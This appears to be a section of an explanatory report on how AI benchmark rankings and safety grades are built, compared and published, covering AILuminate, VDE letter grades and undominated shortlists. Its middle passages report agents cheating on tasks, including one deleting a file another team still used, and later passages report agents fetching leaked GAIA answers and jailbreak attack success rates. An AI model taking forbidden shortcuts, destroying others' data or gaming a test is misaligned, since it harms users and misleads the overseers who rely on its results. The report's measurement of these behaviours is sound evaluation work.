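Hardy and colleagues compared their nine-benchmark leaderboard with four outside tests of agents. They ranked the models first by plain average score and then by an adjusted score meant to remove the effects of scaffolds and missing results. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and the numbers of reversed pairs are calculated from tau, assuming no ties.

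| Outside benchmark | Models | Tau with plain average | Pairs reversed | Tau with adjusted score | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 6 of 21 | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) | 3 of 21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 (−0.17 to 0.87) | 5 of 21 | 0.81 (0.36 to 0.95) | 2 of 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) | about 41 of 190 | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.87) | about 22 of 190 |
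| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 5 of 15 | 0.87 (0.38 to 0.98) | 1 of 15 |

The adjusted score agrees better with all four benchmarks, which suggests that part of the apparent disagreement between them comes from how leaderboards collect results. For the tests with only six or seven models, the intervals are too wide to say much about any one of them. SWE-bench Verified provides the best evidence in the table because it covers 20 models.

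A low tau can also come from noise within each benchmark. A tester can check for this by splitting one benchmark's tasks into random halves and calculating tau between them. If the halves agree no better with each other than with a second benchmark of similar length, this test gives no evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things. Clearer evidence of a difference would be two systems, A and B, with A reliably ahead on one benchmark and B reliably ahead on the other.

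All four outside tests measure success at tasks, and tests of other properties often agree less. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent-safety tests, the median correlation between tests was 0.22. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of pairs of systems would change order between two tests with that correlation. Rankings by paraphrase stability can also reverse. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model Faghih and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, but on SimpleQA it lost first place to a model that declined nearly every question.

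Some safety rankings hold across tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives results for three models released in November 2026. The first two rows show how often a single attack gets past the model's safeguards, and the third shows how often the model cheats when working as an agent.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
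|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The order is the same on all three tests, but the gaps between Astra and Sol are small, and the two weapons tests are similar enough that their agreement is not surprising.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra on its main index. Gray Swan's cheating test reverses that order. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for Fable. The rankings are compatible, and a buyer may reasonably want to know both, because the index mostly measures capability while Gray Swan's test measures whether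 an agent takes forbidden shortcuts.

Astra may not really cheat less than Fable, because its lead could depend on a single scenario. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The published rate is the mean over the 25 scenarios, so each can add at most 4 percentage points. Fable's 4.1% could therefore come from cheating every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. If so, about 36% of bootstrap samples would omit that scenario, and Astra's lead would disappear in all of them. If Fable's cheating is spread over many scenarios, the lead is much more secure.

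The bottom of the list is not open to this doubt. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

In an earlier test, in July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for two Claude models. These rates seem to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but the institute tested older models on different tasks, so they don't show that any two models have changed places.

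The same figures show which differences a test of this size can detect. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate was 6.3 points higher than that of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that cheated least. With the same number of runs for each, that is about three standard errors, so the order of those two is probably real. Repeated runs on the same tasks are not fully independent, so both results are somewhat less certain.

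Epoch AI's results for Fable and Astra also differ between tests. The two were nearly level on its capability index, but on tasks from Epoch's own work, which its staff graded by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. A near-tie on one test is compatible with a clear lead on another, so this isn't a reversal. The work tasks may require skills that the index doesn't measure, or the gap may depend on which tasks Epoch chose and who graded them. A bootstrap over the tasks would test whether the gap depends on the choice of tasks, and a second grader who doesn't know which model wrote each answer would test whether it depends on the grader.

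## Publishing grades, shortlists or profiles

Publishing results as a numbered list makes the strongest claim of any format, because it ranks one system above the other in every pair, including pairs whose order could reverse if the tests were rerun. Other formats leave some pairs unranked or show more of the evidence.

| Form | What a reader can recover | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered ranks | the order of every pair under the tester's weights | the size of the gaps and the reasons for them |
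| Grades or tiers | roughly how good each system is | the order within a grade |
| Undominated set | which systems no other system matches or beats everywhere | the order within the set, and how far behind the rest are |
| Profile table | the score on each property | the tester's view of which properties matter |
| Ranking for one stated use | an order that suits that use | the order for any other use |

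A reader with a profile table and some weights can work out the other four, but can't recover the profile from any of them. That is a strong reason to publish the profile somewhere, but a weaker reason to lead with it, since many readers have no weights and don't want to choose any.

### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses one called AILuminate to grade the safety of chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Testers send each system 12,000 private prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and unqualified medical advice. A panel of language models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, explains that the single overall grade is for non-technical people making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system.

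MLCommons lists version 1.0 as its safety test, along with a draft jailbreak test numbered 0.5. However, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a version 1.1 with the same number of hazard categories as version 1.0.

Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons uses the worse score of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters as its reference. The last column of the table below shows the cut points in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

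| Grade | Rule-breaking responses | Cut points in the jailbreak release |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1%, whatever the reference scores | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to half the reference's rate | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | above 46.3% |

These percentages imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A "Good" system can therefore break the rules on nearly a quarter of the test prompts. Ordinary users would see far fewer bad responses, because the prompts are designed to provoke them, but many buyers would still be surprised that "Good" includes such a system.

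The reference also changes as open models improve. If a system and the reference both break the rules on 2% of prompts, the system is graded Good. If better open models bring the reference down to 1%, the same system becomes Fair without having changed. MLCommons wants the standard to rise like this, and a grade set this way is useful to a buyer whose alternative is a free model. However, grades from two versions of the test can't be compared.

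The overall MLCommons grade pools the responses from all 12 hazards, so good results on some hazards can offset a bad result on another. Suppose the prompts are split equally and a system breaks the rules on 12% of those about self-harm and on none of the others. Its overall rate is 1%, which earns a grade of Very Good if the reference rate is 2%. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and the self-harm grade would show the problem.

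MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for 15 systems from 2024. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. These grades leave 35 of the 105 pairs of systems tied, which seems reasonable for a test whose developers admit to substantial uncertainty.

### Why systems near a cut get the wrong grade

A system whose true rate is exactly at a cut point has about an even chance of landing on either side, however many prompts the tester uses. More prompts only narrow the range of true rates around the cut where mistakes are likely. With 12,000 independent responses and a cut at 7.7%, a system with a true rate of 7.5% has about a one-in-five chance of measuring above the cut, while a system with a true rate of 7.0% has almost no chance.

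Errors by the judging models are a bigger problem, and more prompts don't reduce them. *AILuminate* reports that its judges are much more likely to flag a harmless response than to miss a harmful one, because the designers tuned them that way. The paper argues that this hardly affects grades, since the reference system's score contains the same bias. That is only partly right. Suppose the judges catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and the reference has a true rate of 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

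| True rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Ratio to the reference's measured rate | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.0% | 0.53 | Good |
| 2.0% | Good | 3.8% | 1.00 | Good |
| 3.4% | Fair | 5.0% | 1.33 | Good |
| 6.4% | Poor | 7.6% | 2.03 | Fair |

The bias cancels for a system as safe as the reference, but it pulls all the others towards Good. A perfectly safe system can't get an Excellent if the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of its responses. No system has received an Excellent in either release, and these errors may be part of the reason.

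For the jailbreak release, MLCommons reports that the judges missed 17.1% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. If the 29.7% rate applied to every response, a flawless system would be graded Fair. But three systems were graded Very Good on the ordinary safety test, which uses the same judges, so the rate must be much lower on typical responses. MLCommons probably measured it on a harder sample. Readers need the error rate on the responses that determined a grade to know how far to trust that grade.

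A tester can show this uncertainty by printing two grades, such as "Good or Very Good", when a system's margin of error crosses the cutoff between them. *AILuminate* acknowledges that its error bands can span several grades, but it gives each system only one.

Tiers can also follow the data instead of fixed cut points, with a new tier starting only where two neighbouring systems clearly differ. Ayyagari's bootstrap, with Gemini as judge, separated only three of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard, so those ten models would form four tiers. However, small differences between neighbours can add up within a tier. On the Princeton tracker, neighbouring agents from ninth to fourteenth place differ by at most 0.02 in overall score, but ninth and fourteenth differ by 0.05. That is more than the largest gap between any two neighbours on the tracker, which is 0.04 between sixth and seventh place.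 Members of the same tier may therefore not be equally good, even if no two neighbours clearly differ.

### A separate letter for each value

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), also known as VDE SPEC 90012, sets out the rules for a grading scheme from the German electrical engineering association VDE. A product gets no overall grade, but a separate letter from A (best) to G for each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. A buyer can see that one product is better on privacy and another on transparency. The scheme sets no minimum grades, but a company or public body can add its own, such as a B for privacy.

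Assessors start with detailed questions, such as whether the developer has documented where the data came from. Each answer gets a letter, which counts as a number from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessors average the numbers within each criterion and round to a whole letter, then average the criteria within each value and round again. Halves round towards the worse letter, so an A and a B average to a B.

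Rounding twice can lower a product's grade by a letter. If one criterion has answers A and B and another has B and C, the criterion grades round down to B and C, and the overall grade then rounds down to C, even though the average of the four answers is exactly B.

On some questions, a G makes the whole criterion a G, whatever the other answers are. This veto doesn't carry over to the reliability grade, which is an ordinary average of two criteria, one for design and one for operation. A G on one and an A on the other would give the product a D for reliability, the middle of the scale. The veto would protect buyers better if it also capped the letter they see.

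The letter grades also reflect precautions more than results. The questions about reliability in operation, for example, cover fall-back mechanisms, alerts and secure failure. An A therefore doesn't give a buyer a failure rate, and a careful developer's product could still be inconsistent.

There is little public evidence that buyers use these letters. VDE still cites the specification among its criteria for trustworthy AI, alongside a newer quality standard from the MISSION KI project. VDE's *MISSION KI* presents that standard as a way for public purchasers to compare AI products on the same criteria.

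### Shortlists of undominated systems

An undominated set needs neither weights nor cut points. The table shows how the tracker's set grows as the tester adds properties, and how large it would be on average if the measures were unrelated.

| Properties compared | Undominated agents, by published rank | Number | Expected number for unrelated measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2 | 1 | 1 |
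| Consistency and predictability | 1, 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| With robustness | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 5 | 6.3 |
| With safety | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 5 | 9.1 |
| All twelve metrics | all except 11, 13 and 15 | 12 | nearly 15 |

To calculate the last column, sort the agents by the first measure. The agent in place k is undominated only if it scores higher on the second measure than every agent above it, which has a chance of 1/k if the measures are unrelated. For 15 agents, these chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15, so the expected number of undominated agents is about 3.3. Each further measure repeats the step.

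With twelve metrics, the shortlist includes nearly every agent in the table. The ninth-ranked agent trails GPT-5.5 on nine metrics and ties with it on two, but stays on the list because it scores 0.47 for harm severity and GPT-5.5 scores 0.45. The fourteenth-ranked agent, which gets 28% of its tasks right, also qualifies. A shortlist of undominated systems is therefore useful only when it compares them on three or four broad properties, preferably after pass marks have removed the systems nobody would use.

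The shortlist also depends on how ties are treated. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) exclude a model only if another is strictly better on every property. They reason that a user who cares only about a property on which two models tie has no reason to reject either. On the tracker's printed scores, their definition would add the fourth- and fifth-ranked agents to the shortlist, making it the top seven.

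Shan and colleagues' main contribution is a method for finding the set from human votes, of the kind collected by sites where people compare two anonymous answers. Voters judge one property at a time, such as code or mathematics. The method compares each undecided model with random opponents and records its share of wins on each property. Under the standard statistical model of such votes, ranking the models by win share gives the same order as ranking them by underlying quality, so a model that is dominated on win shares is also dominated on quality, and vice versa. After each round, the method classifies the models whose status is clear and uses the remaining votes for the others.

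The method put three models in the undominated set when applied to votes collected up to July 2025 on code, mathematics and following instructions. It needed substantially fewer votes than methods that sample all models equally, but close contests still require many. With 15 models, four properties and a 5% risk of error, the default settings require about 24,000 votes per undecided model on each property before the method can act on a gap of ten percentage points. A tester who wants a guaranteed shortlist of nearly equal models may not be able to collect enough votes.

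### Profiles for one application

A company choosing an AI system for one job can measure fewer things in more detail. For *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems built small working versions of three applications: one that moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a chatbot that answers from documentation, and an agent for office support. They ran models in each one and stored every result with the dataset, settings and version that produced it. Their software doesn't compare results from different conditions, and it shows how much evidence supports each entry.

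The results seem to justify this strictness, because an average would have hidden large differences between deployments. The same configuration change improved a model's sorting of user requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and made no difference in a third.

They also found that a system's own report can overstate its success. Of 216 pieces of migrated database code checked against a real Oracle database, 108 were demonstrably correct. A language model that judged whether the migrated code kept its original meaning changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with random sampling turned off. They also score an agent that does nothing, since a metric that gives it a good score must be faulty.

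Grynets and colleagues don't offer a general ranking, and some of their comparisons rest on small samples or single runs. A profile like this is the best guide for a company with the same application, but it is little help to anyone else.

### Measurement trees

A published summary can also show every level of measurement behind the overall result. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, propose measurement trees in *Branching Out* (2025). The lowest level of a tree holds the data. Each point above summarises the points below it using a stated formula, which can vary between points, and the top holds the overall result.

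One of their examples has four data points: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the tester pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 2, and averages at each level, the pairs score 2 and 2 and the top score is 2. If the tester puts the 1 in a group by itself, the groups score 1 and 2.33, and the top score falls to 1.67. Only the grouping has changed. The trees show this, but a reader who saw only the two top scores would think that the data had changed.

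Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and suitable formulas have a partial order, in which one tree ranks above another only if it is at least as good at every point. This order ranks no more pairs than dominance at the lowest level does, so a tree of the tracker's scores would still leave 12 of the 15 agents undominated on the twelve metrics. The researchers consider trees better for describing a system than for comparing systems, at least until trees can show uncertainty. Trees are useful in practice because readers can stop at the top if they are short of time, or trace a surprising score to its source.

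### How people use ratings

People act on a single order. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), the economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that when *U.S. News & World Report* printed numbered ranks, an American college that rose one place received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the ranks had no effect, even though readers had the data and the method to work them out. Buyers of AI systems may be more careful than college applicants, but the result suggests that readers may not build their own ranking from a profile.

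It is also a reason for caution about numbered ranks. If moving up or down one place changes what people choose, then a swap caused by noise will too, such as a reversal of the 0.01 gap between the tracker's first and second agents.

A public rating can also make producers compete. MLCommons cites car safety ratings, under which the share of five-star cars in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86%. Changes in laws and technology over the same years weaken this evidence, as does MLCommons' interest in ratings. It is planning an AILuminate "Risk Label" (MLCommons, 2026). Five-star ratings also stop helping most buyers choose once 86% of cars have them.

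Competition on one number can do harm if other properties decline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes studies in which training to improve one property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A well-designed index can measure both sides of the most obvious trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones.

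Even expert readers lose detail when they work from grades. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate, and that safety fell under jailbreak attempts for every model tested. These findings may concern different models, though the wording suggests they are the same. The jailbreak release doesn't name its 39 systems, and MLCommons says that it focused on open models. Four of the 39 kept their grade under attack, so if their scores fell, the grades didn't show it.

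Profiles are harder to game, because a developer has to improve every measure instead of only the easiest one. But they are easy to quote selectively. The tracker lists a score of 1.00 for coping with tool failures for eight of its 15 agents, including the agent in last place, so each of their developers could truthfully advertise a perfect result. Profiles also tend to have gaps. Gray Swan publishes 78 separate model reports, but its cheating test covers only 20 models.

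For a public table that serves many kinds of user, a few broad tiers with a link to the full profile are probably best. A ranking from first to last makes more sense for a stated use, where somebody can defend the weights. Unlike "most reliable", "best for unsupervised airline bookings" is a claim that buyers can check against their own needs.

### What a published ranking should disclose

Complete openness would defeat some tests. MLCommons keeps half of its prompts and the details of its judges secret, because a developer could use the judges as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. The following can nearly always be public:

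- The exact system tested, with its filters and settings. Mistral Large was Fair on AILuminate by itself and Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer who leaves out the filter gets a worse system than the better grade suggests.
- The formulas and the scores behind the total. Four outside readers independently alerted the Princeton team to the error in its outcome-consistency formula. Published components also exposed the misassigned tier in the Composite Reliability Score.
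- The weights, scales and cut points, with the date the tester chose them. A date after the results came in would raise the suspicion that the tester picked them to favour a system.
- An interval for each rank or grade, which would reveal neighbours that a rerun could reverse.
- The judge and its error rates on responses like those in the test. These would reveal grades that reflect false alarms.
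- What the tester did to look for leaked answers. When the Princeton team checked, it found the answers to GAIA in a file that agents could open, and agents that went straight to online copies of the test.
- The tasks and languages covered. In English, Gemma 2 9b was Very Good and the filtered Mistral Large was Good. In French, MLCommons gave them the opposite grades.
- The systems left out, and why. The French results cover three systems and name three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Without that note, first place would look like a win over the whole market.
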